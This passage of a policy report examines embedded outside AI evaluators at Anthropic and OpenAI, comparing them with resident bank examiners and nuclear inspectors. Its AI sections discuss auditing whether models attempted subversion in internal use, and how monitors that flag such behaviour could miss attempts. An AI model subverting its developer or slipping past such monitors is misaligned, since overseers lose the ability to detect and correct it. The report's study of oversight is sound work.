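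OpenAI's defence is that embedding is new. A spokesperson told NPR that the industry has no established standards for it and that the company expects to deepen these relationships, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. Evaluators can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left Altman's promise out of its announcement and cited only the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding.

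The dispute grew sharper in early December, once the work was under way. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He also objected to Meinke complaining while talks were still going on.

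These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The largest reinforcement learning run provides a great deal of material but covers only one part of one model's training, so whether it is enough depends on the claim being assessed. The material could help Apollo judge whether that run encouraged subversion, but not whether earlier training did or how other models behaved in internal use.

Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how firm the limit is. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Meinke's complaint shows that an embedded evaluator can publicly criticise its host while its staff are still working there, which would be much riskier for an employee.

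### Secrets and later jobs

Developers also object to embedding because they worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who learned at Anthropic which training method had worked might reveal it at OpenAI just by asking a more pointed question, without copying anything.

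The companies deal with this mostly by restricting equipment and screening people. OpenAI's summer visitors worked on devices that stayed in the building, and Transluce's staff must pass OpenAI's screening. METR has had security problems of its own. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later the same attackers or others probed METR's systems. METR believes no sensitive information was involved.

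Such controls do little to stop people from using what they remember when they change jobs. Transluce's terms set no cooling-off period, and the reported terms for METR and Apollo don't bar evaluators from joining a developer later. Confidentiality duties presumably continue after the work ends, but they are hard to enforce against someone who uses what they learned to avoid a rival's mistakes. The US conflict-of-interest laws that would bind a CAISI employee don't apply to these outside evaluators, so a METR tester who wanted a job at Anthropic would be subject only to METR's rules and her contract.

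A cooling-off period also wouldn't cover a developer that bought the evaluator itself. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Even a failed offer could make an evaluator's owners think about the price while its staff are judging the buyer's models. The reasoning in the evaluators' open letter about business ties applies at least as strongly to possible buyers.

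### Contact with capability teams

Embedding evaluators mainly narrows the gap between developers and outsiders. Its effect on the gap between safety and capability teams depends on whom the evaluators meet. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. If capability teams already tell those colleagues too little, they can tell METR just as little and still follow the company's guidance.

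METR's staff can nevertheless reach people who build models. For the report on research speed, they interviewed Anthropic researchers, presumably including capability staff, about how much AI contributed to training new models. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much development was accelerating. But that work was separate from the embedding, and an interview creates a much weaker tie than months of working together.

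OpenAI's agreements allow evaluators to talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work under assessment, but only those the company has approved. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, argues that talking freely with employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators limited to an approved list will probably miss some of these, because whoever writes the list has to know in advance who has something important to say. The list also rules out the chance conversations that turn people who sit near each other into colleagues.

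Goodfire may have the most direct influence on capability work. Its staff will study models' internal workings during training and help OpenAI's researchers find and correct unwanted behaviour. The people who train the models would then have a practical reason to talk to Goodfire's staff every week. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and he has a point. Evaluators who help fix a model may also have to evaluate their own fixes later.

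There are a few signs of changed practice. OpenAI said that the summer pilot's findings had strengthened its safeguards, and McCandlish promised new safety and security measures at Anthropic but did not attribute them to embedded evaluators. Neither company has reported that an embedded evaluator led a capability team to change how it designs training tasks or decides what to launch. It would be early to expect such changes, since by mid-December METR's team had been inside Anthropic for about two months and Transluce had just started at OpenAI.

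An engineer seconded to a government evaluator returns to her team with experience of testing. Embedding outside evaluators in a developer doesn't provide this, but the developer could get some of the same benefit by assigning a capability engineer to work beside them for a few months. This would avoid most of the delay and legal trouble of a secondment.

### What six people can cover

Six people is a small team to evaluate a frontier developer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, one of several specialists quoted in Global Security Mag, argued that METR's researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He wanted the company to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would copy the arrangement.

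Both views are compatible with the results so far. The summer pilot at OpenAI took about six person-weeks and found several weaknesses. Apollo's six people will have roughly 100 person-weeks, so they can reasonably expect to find problems if there are any, though it is much harder to show that there are none.

Apollo claims that OpenAI's models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. If the team carefully read 3,000 randomly chosen records and found no attempts, it could be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate was below about three in 3,000, or one in 1,000. If the models had carried out a million tasks in that time, they could still have made as many as 1,000 attempts.

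OpenAI will show Apollo the behaviour its monitors have flagged, which should contain far more attempts than a random sample. But searching only flagged behaviour would miss whatever the monitors missed, so Apollo also has to test the monitors, as METR and Redwood did in the summer.

AI agents could read more of the records, but they can't yet reliably replace people. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A small team that relies on such agents has to spend part of its time checking their work.

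## Bank examiners: stationed in banks and rotated between them

American bank regulators have placed their own staff inside the largest banks since the 1990s, long before Anthropic gave METR's researchers desks and laptops. Bank examiners are public officials, and a bank can't refuse them entry or decide what they may publish. Unlike secondees, they have no job at the bank to return to. Still, regulators have worried for decades that examiners grow too close to the people they oversee, and rotating them between banks is one of the main remedies.

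### Why examiners work at the bank

Several agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees banks with a national charter. Banks with a state charter answer to their state's regulator and to a federal one, which is either the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or Fed) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

A team of examiners typically visits a small bank every 12 or 18 months. They read loan files, meet the managers and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge.

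A visit every year or so is not enough for a bank with trading desks in several countries. According to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*, the OCC therefore began keeping examiners in residence at large banks to watch management closely and continuously. Even resident examiners can't check everything. *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations*, an older report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how examiners at large banks followed management's reports, met key officials and chose which operations to look at in detail. That approach depends on the examiner's judgement, and some operations get less scrutiny than others.

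Bank examination teams are far larger than METR's six people at Anthropic. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, says regional banks have dozens of full-time examiners and the biggest have hundreds, with a dozen or more examinations under way at once. It calls these figures anecdotal and has an interest in making supervision look burdensome.

### Rules against getting too close

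The simplest rule is to move examiners to another bank after a fixed time. The OCC and the Fed have rotated senior staff on large banks every five years. The FDIC doesn't let the examiner in charge of a small bank stay for more than two examinations in a row, but in 2024 the GAO found that it had no such rule for the case managers who supervise large banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The GAO recommended rotation partly because it reduces any single employee's influence, which is useful even if nobody has become too friendly with a bank.

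A second rule restricts the examiner's next job. Congress passed it in 2004, after a Senate investigation of Riggs Bank in Washington. The OCC's examiner in charge at Riggs had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering, and then took a senior job there. Under the rule, someone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year in government may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. The regulator can ban violators from the industry for up to five years or fine them up to $250,000. In 2016 the Fed extended the restriction to more of its supervisory staff.

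The one-year bar on examiners joining banks they supervised is stricter than the limits on former CAISI staff, who may go straight to a developer. If the same rule applied to AI evaluators, an engineer lent by OpenAI to lead the testing of OpenAI's models couldn't return to the company for a year, which would make an ordinary secondment impossible. She could return at once if she had tested only other companies' models. The rule has the same gap in banking, where an examiner can join a competitor of the bank she examined.

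Rules of this kind need records, and the agencies have been careless with them. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC had no policy of checking its data on conflicts of interest when it picked a team to examine a bank. GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that the FDIC's process for reviewing the work of departing examiners was incomplete. Such reviews can catch leniency that nobody noticed while the examiner worked there.

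In December 2013, a panel of foreign and former supervisors that the OCC had invited to assess its work recommended moving resident examiners out of the banks. The panel argued that examiners who share an office with colleagues assigned to other banks can compare what they see. This would help because an examiner who spends every day in one bank may come to think its habits are normal. Resident examination has nevertheless continued, and the Bank Policy Institute, in an account that draws on a survey from the end of 2023, describes examiners as resident at all large banks.

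### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted to know why his institution had failed to see the financial crisis coming. He gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access to find out, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Beim's report became public in 2011 through the official commission on the crisis.

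Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting. If that is at all typical, a five-year limit comes much too late. But Beim traced much of the trouble to the New York Fed's own hierarchy. Staff wanted to know what their bosses thought before they gave an opinion, and decisions were delayed until there was consensus. He urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up and to encourage them when they did.

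Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked on compliance at banks, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired in the following years. She joined in October 2011, examined Goldman Sachs, and concluded that it had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change the finding and dismissed her in May 2012 after she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in September 2014. In one, the head of the Fed's team at Goldman called Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the examiners then raised it with Goldman rather gently.

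The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had fired her purely because of her performance. Goldman said it had a policy on conflicts. A federal judge dismissed her suit in April 2014, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. The law she sued under protects bank examiners who report a possible violation of a law or regulation, but the Fed guidance on conflicts that she cited was only advice. The courts therefore never decided whether Goldman's policy was adequate or why she lost her job.

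Whoever was right, Segarra had been stationed at Goldman for only seven months and had no long friendship with its managers to protect, so she had the independence that rotation is meant to provide. But her finding had to pass through senior officials who dealt with Goldman regularly. An AI evaluator that rotates its engineers but keeps the same director in charge of relations with each developer could have the same problem.

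In another case involving Goldman, an employee who had previously worked at the New York Fed admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend still employed there, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. A bar on taking certain jobs would do little to prevent such a leak, because the documents came from the friend who had stayed at the Fed.

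### State and federal examiners taking turns

Cases like these can't show whether a different overseer would have been tougher. The best evidence on that question comes from an arrangement Congress made to spare banks two examinations a year. Since the mid-1990s, state regulators have alternated with the Fed or the FDIC in examining many state-chartered banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the fixed alternation to compare the two kinds of examiner at the same banks. Ordinary comparisons are misleading because banks choose their charters, and a weak bank may choose a regulator it expects to be lenient. The alternation avoids this problem because a fixed schedule determined which examiner came. The main sample covers 6,626 banks and 45,102 examinations from 1996 to 2010. It includes only banks rated 1 or 2 going into the examination, because banks in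 worse condition don't take part in the alternation.

The main calculation is a regression of this form:

rating = β × (1 if the examination is federal, 0 if state) + bank effect + quarter effect + error

The bank effect removes everything permanent about a bank, such as a cautious founder, and the quarter effect removes whatever hit all banks at once, such as a recession. β is then the average difference between federal and state ratings of the same bank. Federal ratings were 0.095 points higher, which means worse, with a standard error of 0.011. If ratings move one notch at a time, roughly one examination in ten comes out a notch worse because the examiners are federal. The average difference is about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time.

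The gap appeared in all six components. It was largest for management (0.119), where examiners have the most discretion, and smallest for liquidity (0.057). Counts of rating changes show the same pattern.

| Banks | Downgrades, federal | Downgrades, state | Upgrades, federal | Upgrades, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 476 (73%) | 179 (27%) | 111 (35%) | 206 (65%) |
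| Non-members | 3,189 (60%) | 2,102 (40%) | 1,221 (46%) | 1,413 (54%) |
| All | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The ratio across all banks is nearer 1.6 to 1, but it rises to about 2.2 to 1 for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the ones that signal real concern. State examiners also reversed some of the federal strictness at the next examination, so an average bank's rating went up and down from one examination to the next.

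After a federal examination, banks reported slightly more bad loans, slightly more capital and lower profits, but they didn't lend less. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks adjusted their books in preparation for the stricter examiners. A developer that knew which evaluator was coming next, and when, could prepare in the same way.

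### Was the stricter examiner right?

In a letter about the January 2012 draft of the study, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), which represents the state regulators, argued that a harsher rating isn't automatically the correct one, that rating a bank takes judgement, and that state examiners know local conditions. It also denied that the examinations were independent. State and federal examiners talk regularly, often take part in each other's work and normally agree on the rating when they examine a bank jointly.

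The lack of independence between the two sides' ratings weakens the finding less than it seems to. Constant discussion should pull their ratings together, so the gap might be even larger between examiners who never spoke. Leaving out the bigger banks, where joint examinations are common, didn't change the result either.

It is harder to tell whether the federal or state ratings were right, but Agarwal and colleagues offer some evidence. The gap between the two ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their crisis bailout money, and where the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets at deeper discounts. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was also 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5. This held after controlling for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much the two regulators disagreed in either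 direction.

These are correlations, as the study notes, and lenient regulators were not assigned to states at random. They still fit better with the view that state examiners acted too late than with the view that federal examiners were needlessly harsh. *Inconsistent Regulators*, as published in 2014, states in its abstract that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, whereas the draft stated this as fact.

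The researchers also studied how ratings changed when alternation began. Until then, federal and state examiners had both covered these banks in every cycle. The researchers matched about 1,000 banks, some that started alternating and some that had national regulators throughout, and followed them for two years before and two years after the change. Ratings at the alternating banks improved by 0.081 points relative to the others, although nothing suggests that the banks had become safer.

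Simple averaging can't fully explain a drop of that size. If the stricter federal view had prevailed in every examination before the change and in half of them afterwards, the average rating should have fallen by about half of 0.095, or a little under 0.05. The estimates are rough, so the difference may be noise, or federal examiners may have softened somewhat once they shared the job. In either case, alternating between strict and lenient examiners produced weaker oversight than using the strict ones every time. Testing would probably lose some rigour too if, say, UK AISI and a more lenient body tested a developer's models in alternate years.

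### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations, which they called control, confusion and corruption.

"Control" means that state regulators care more about the local economy and don't want to hurt its banks. The evidence for this is strong. State examiners were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. The gap between federal and state ratings widened by about half when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and it also widened when house prices fell.

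"Confusion" here means a lack of money and skill. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard, though these effects were smaller and statistically weaker. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

Most of the evidence did not support "corruption", which includes the hope of a job at a bank, as an explanation for leniency. Neither convictions of officials for corruption nor rankings of states' integrity laws predicted leniency. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them later went to work in finance, which is the opposite of what the revolving-door theory predicts. The study concludes that there is no support for the corruption explanation, but this is a bit too confident. States with high public spending per person, which some economists treat as a sign of poor government, did have more lenient examiners,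 and that association was about as large as the one with unemployment. The study also uses moves into finance both as a sign of examiners' quality and as a test of the revolving door. If better examiners are stricter and also get more job offers, their quality could hide some leniency that the offers caused.

The 2012 draft had taken the opposite view. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) complained that it offered no evidence for calling state supervisors "captured" by the banks they oversaw. The later draft thanks CSBS for its feedback.

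For an AI evaluator, control may be the most worrying of the three. A government that wants its own developers to win an international race has a reason to be lenient with them, much as a state does with its local banks. Rotating the staff wouldn't help, because the replacements would work for the same government. The alternation in banking changed the whole agency, so its results are not direct evidence about replacing one examiner with a colleague.

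### Examiners who leave for the industry

Three of the four researchers, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), then studied careers in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, using the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former staff of bank regulators. Cochrane (2014) reads their data as showing that about 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulation and industry in a given year, and that the flow had doubled since the financial crisis.

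*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), the researchers' own summary on Liberty Street Economics, describes two views of staff moves between regulators and banks. Critics think the prospect of a bank job makes regulators lenient, while others think it helps agencies attract skilled people. If examiners trade leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for banks when enforcement is strict, because banks have no leniency to reward. But if banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules, more should leave when enforcement is strict, because that knowledge becomes more valuable.

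Lucca and colleagues compared states and periods and found that both departures and arrivals rose during intense enforcement, with arrivals rising more. This fits the second view, which they call "regulatory schooling", better than a trade of favours. The evidence is useful but indirect. People choose whether to post a CV and what to put in it, and totals for a whole state could hide a few examiners who went easy on a future employer. Schooling can also do harm, because an examiner who expects to sell her knowledge of the rules has some reason to like complicated ones.

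The same data show that regulators struggle to keep good staff. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88% of those who began work in regulation in 1988 were still in it three years later, compared with only 64% of those who began in 2008. The best educated left soonest. The researchers warn that limits on moving to industry could make recruitment even harder.

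### Does a new inspector do better?

The clearest test of whether replacing the individual helps comes from a laboratory. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), the economist Klaus Abbink had volunteers play a bribery game for real money. One player, acting as a firm, could offer a payment to another, acting as an official. The official could keep the payment whether or not they granted the firm's request, and granting it harmed the other participants. In one version the same two people played together every round, and in the other each firm was randomly assigned a new official every round.

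In the experiment, rotation cut bribes by almost half and harmful decisions by about two thirds. There is little reason to bribe an official who can keep the money and never see the firm again, whereas two people who meet repeatedly can learn to trust each other. But the experiment's design favours rotation. Officials changed every round, which no agency could manage, and they needed no knowledge of the firm, so moving them lost no expertise. The experiment also concerns outright bribes, and nobody accused the New York Fed's examiners of taking bribes.

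Field studies come closer to the familiarity that develops in ordinary work. Ball, Siemsen and Shah, in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), linked US Food and Drug Administration inspections of plants making medical products to later recalls. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was about a fifth higher after the second visit and more than half higher after the third, probably because returning investigators look less hard at what they have already approved. But the agency might also send investigators back to plants it was already worried about, which would make recalls more common after repeat visits even if the inspections were sound.

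Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition* (2018) helps to separate these possibilities because it counts the violations inspectors reported rather than what went wrong later. It covers restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. An inspector new to a restaurant reported between 12.7% and 17.5% more violations than one making a second visit. Part of the difference arose because inspectors vary in strictness, so a new inspector applies a different standard. The rest came from seeing the restaurant for the first time, an advantage that is gone by the inspector's next visit.

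An inspector can easily understand a restaurant kitchen in an afternoon, and can spot violations such as a warm refrigerator with little knowledge of the particular business. These results therefore probably overstate what an inspector new to a bank or an AI developer would find there.

### The price in knowledge

None of these studies measures how much an inspector forgets or has to relearn when she moves, which could be a lot at complex firms. Suppose an examiner needs six months to understand a big bank. With a five-year limit, she spends a tenth of her time there learning. An engineer who also needs six months to understand an AI developer, but moves after a year, spends half of her time there learning.

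Shorter postings may make sense in frontier AI anyway, because knowledge of the field goes out of date so quickly. But they also help the firm, whose staff can wait for an awkward examiner to leave. Staggering the moves would limit both problems. If one member of a six-person team left every six months, each would serve three years, and five people who knew the developer could brief each newcomer. Nuclear regulators face the same choice, and they also limit how long an inspector stays at one plant.

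Rotating examiners between banks does much less for relations inside each bank. An examiner who moves to a second bank brings a sense of good practice and can tell the bank that its controls are poor. But she doesn't bring its traders and risk managers together, and no trader spends time as an examiner and then returns. Examiners mainly affect senior executives, who reported in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that they spent 42% of their time on compliance or examiners' demands. The survey doesn't cover traders, and neither the rating study nor the study of careers measured whether a bank's risk managers had more say after a strict examination.

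## Nuclear power: resident inspectors and engineers on loan

American nuclear plants have two overseers that staff their work differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, stations its own inspectors at each plant, much as bank regulators do at the largest banks. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body funded by the plant owners, borrows engineers and managers from those owners to review other companies' plants, then returns them to their employers. INPO's loans are the nearest precedent for lending a developer's engineers to an AI evaluator, although INPO is part of the industry, not the government.

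### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there worked out what was happening in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from it.

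The presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to set its own safety standards and check that plants met them, and the utilities founded INPO that December. They also acted out of self-interest, because one company's accident had damaged public trust in all of them and the NRC had stopped issuing new operating licences for months.

The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO's founding "an unusual step", because the utilities that oversee it also gave it enough authority to press any one of them to change. According to *INPO status and evaluation program*, INPO's staff grew from 36 to 260 and its budget from $11 million to $32 million in its first few years, and by the end of 1981 it had evaluated 50 operating stations.

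### Loans and peer reviews

Loaned employees typically spend 18 months to two years at INPO and take part in many reviews. In recent decades they have made up perhaps a quarter to a third of its staff of 350 to 400. INPO also borrows peer evaluators, who come from a plant for a single review and then return to their jobs.

An employee on loan to INPO keeps her job at her utility. INPO's funding comes mainly from its members' dues, so the industry bears the cost of the loan whether INPO or the utility pays her salary.

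According to an NRC account of an early INPO review of a plant's training programmes, INPO chose a team manager and recruited the peers, who then read parts of the utility's self-assessment and six months of its reports on unusual events. Reviews of a whole plant are larger. At Nine Mile Point in New York in 2021, 20 evaluators followed jobs across the site for two weeks and identified five strengths and two areas for improvement (Bradshaw, 2021). INPO grades plants from 1, the best, to 4, and Nine Mile Point held a 2.

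The reviewers learn from these visits too. After INPO evaluated the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, the plant's vice president, Kevin Davison, told the Utilities Service Alliance (2019) that his staff had learned from the team and would join reviews at other plants. INPO mostly borrows people who run plants, such as operators, maintenance supervisors and engineers. Their counterparts at an AI company would be capability staff at least as much as safety researchers.

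Utilities generally treat a loan to INPO as preparation for a senior job, and many nuclear executives have worked there. As with the defence exchanges, though, employers may be lending people they already plan to promote.

INPO gives its report to the utility and lets NRC staff read it, but doesn't publish it, so plant staff can be frank about their problems without the press reporting them. Critics of Nine Mile Point once asked the NRC to obtain and release the reports, arguing that INPO was working in place of the regulator and owed the public the same openness. The results don't always stay secret. Bradshaw, a trade union official, disclosed the plant's grade on his union's website.

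### Why utilities take the reviews seriously

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is the best-known account of INPO's influence and draws on more than a hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before 1979 and credits INPO with much of the later improvement. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere, so each had an interest in how well the others ran their plants.

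INPO uses this interest at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where its president shows them how every company's plants rate. An executive will find it much harder to dismiss having the worst score among their peers than to dismiss a regulator's criticism as bureaucratic. The executives who see the scores can also change budgets and replace managers.

Reactor owners also have a financial stake in safety, both at their own plants and at others. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a poor rating costs a member money every year. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's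 plant.

The NRC's ability to close a plant gives INPO's advice more force. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had pressed for years, without much success, for the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

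The Peach Bottom case supports Rees's view that INPO could reach executives whom a regulator would find hard to remove. But INPO's peer pressure failed there until the government stopped the plant from earning money. Rees relied largely on people inside the system, who might overrate its success, and he published eight years before the industry's worst near miss since Three Mile Island.

### The NRC's resident inspectors

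NRC inspectors spend far more time at the plants than INPO's reviewers do. The NRC's *Benchmarking* counts 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations. If INPO sent 20 people to each location for two weeks every other year, the visits would take about 1,140 person-weeks a year, or the work of some 25 people.

Rules reproduced by FindLaw require a plant to provide office space for a resident inspector, with 250 square feet as a guideline. The NRC supplies the furniture and equipment. The plant must also give inspectors the same access as its regular employees. OpenAI's outside evaluators don't have this kind of access, and no law helps them if the company refuses a request.

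The NRC has repeatedly lengthened the time an inspector may stay at one plant.

| Date | Rule on tours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | Three years at most | Fear that inspectors would lose their objectivity |
| 1981 | Five years | High moving costs and turnover |
| 1982 | Extensions beyond five years, case by case | Risk of losing trained inspectors |
| From fiscal 1998 | Seven years, phased in as a pilot | Saving $1.75 million in relocation costs |
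| 2024 | Repeat tours at the same plant allowed | Shortage of other qualified candidates, among other factors |
| 2025 | Ten years | Continued difficulty in filling posts |

Callan's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) traces the first four changes. The NRC estimated that inspectors who moved in the early 1980s lost an average of about $7,700. In 1983 the GAO argued that the NRC had better ways to protect objectivity than forcing inspectors to move. Callan thought the five-year limit had helped, partly because a new inspector sees a plant with fresh eyes, but his figures measure experience and turnover, not objectivity.

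Most inspectors appear to have left their plants long before the limit. In November 1997 ordinary resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in 1994. If all tours were the same length, each would last about 2.7 years, twice the 1997 average. The share of inspectors leaving the programme each year doubled over the same period, from 11% to 22.3%. The NRC was sending some new hires to plants within six months, before they had finished qualifying.

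Recruitment is still difficult. Hanson (2025) supported the ten-year limit in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* because having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. In September, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) recorded the Commission's approval of the limit, along with permission for inspectors to telework full-time for up to three years after a tour. The NRC expected to lose about 10.8% of its staff in fiscal 2025 and was under a hiring freeze with few exceptions (NRC, 2025). Even before the freeze, hiring someone took an average of 148 days, against a federal target of 80 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2024).

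A posting at a plant also seems to help an inspector's career less than a loan to INPO helps an engineer's. In 2024 the commissioners told staff to make the posts more attractive by considering resident experience when filling senior jobs. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024) notes that they had given similar instructions before. Other agencies also have trouble filling such posts. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, dropped its tour limit in 2022 because it worried more about empty posts than about lost objectivity.

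As well as limiting residents' tours, the NRC requires them to spend at least a week a year inspecting at another site, under its manual *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025). Their managers must watch them at work each year where practicable and record their objectivity in performance reviews. Under the manual, hostility towards a company is as much a failure of objectivity as favouritism. Managers also ask plants for feedback on inspectors, which is fair to the plants but could make inspectors reluctant to annoy them.

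The NRC's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those for most federal employees. It bars certain staff from owning shares in listed nuclear companies, whether or not they work on those companies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that 11 employees had admitted holding forbidden shares. In the cases it had finished investigating, it found no sign that the employees had worked on matters involving the companies.

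The same report describes a more serious lapse among senior managers. In 2019, people from the industry asked these managers at a private meeting to stop experiments on a type of electrical explosion that can start fires. An NRC manager stopped the experiments that day. The agency later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, at a duplicate cost of about $377,000. Moving inspectors between plants would not have prevented this, because the residents' tour limits don't cover senior managers.

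### The safety record since 1979

No American commercial power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year to fewer than one. In the NRC's latest yearly assessment, 90 of 95 reactors were in the highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

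Loans to INPO may have contributed, but nobody can say how much. After 1979 the NRC also required better control rooms, emergency procedures and operator training, and put inspectors at every plant. Companies replaced unreliable equipment and closed some of their worst reactors. Mergers put the remaining plants under fewer, more experienced companies, and the NRC at one point counted only 27 INPO members. Every utility with a nuclear plant had joined INPO, so researchers have no plants outside it for comparison.

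Nuclear plants had another advantage because safe operation is often profitable. A plant that avoids sudden shutdowns sells more electricity. An NRC study of deregulation in American aviation, American railways and British nuclear power found that competition could coexist with reasonable safety, especially where safety and productivity went together. But it also found that safety had suffered in all three industries, notably from financial pressure, mergers and staff cuts.

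### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had both resident inspectors and INPO reviews while acid ate through the lid of its reactor vessel. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which can leak through cracked nozzles on the lid and corrode the surrounding steel.

1. During the late 1990s, boric acid and rust from the leak collected in places where staff could see them. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists clogged filters in the radiation monitors, deposits on air coolers and large amounts of acid on the lid itself.
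2. In spring 2000, when the plant was shut for refuelling, someone showed the resident inspector a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid, which GAO (2004) reproduces. It didn't lead to any NRC action.
3. In August 2001, after finding dangerous cracks at a similar plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked operators to check their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling in spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.
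4. On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles came across a cavity of about 20 to 30 square inches. It went through 6.63 inches of steel to a thin stainless steel liner that engineers had never meant to hold back the reactor's pressure, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

If the liner had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. The emergency systems might have coped, but the plant had come closer to another major accident than its overseers realised.

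That September, the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. The NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on experience at other plants, Davis-Besse had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had failed to put together what it already knew. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. GAO also blamed inspections and assessments that gave an incomplete picture of the plant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save FirstEnergy money had strongly influenced the delay in shutting down the plant. The agency's chairman disputed this.

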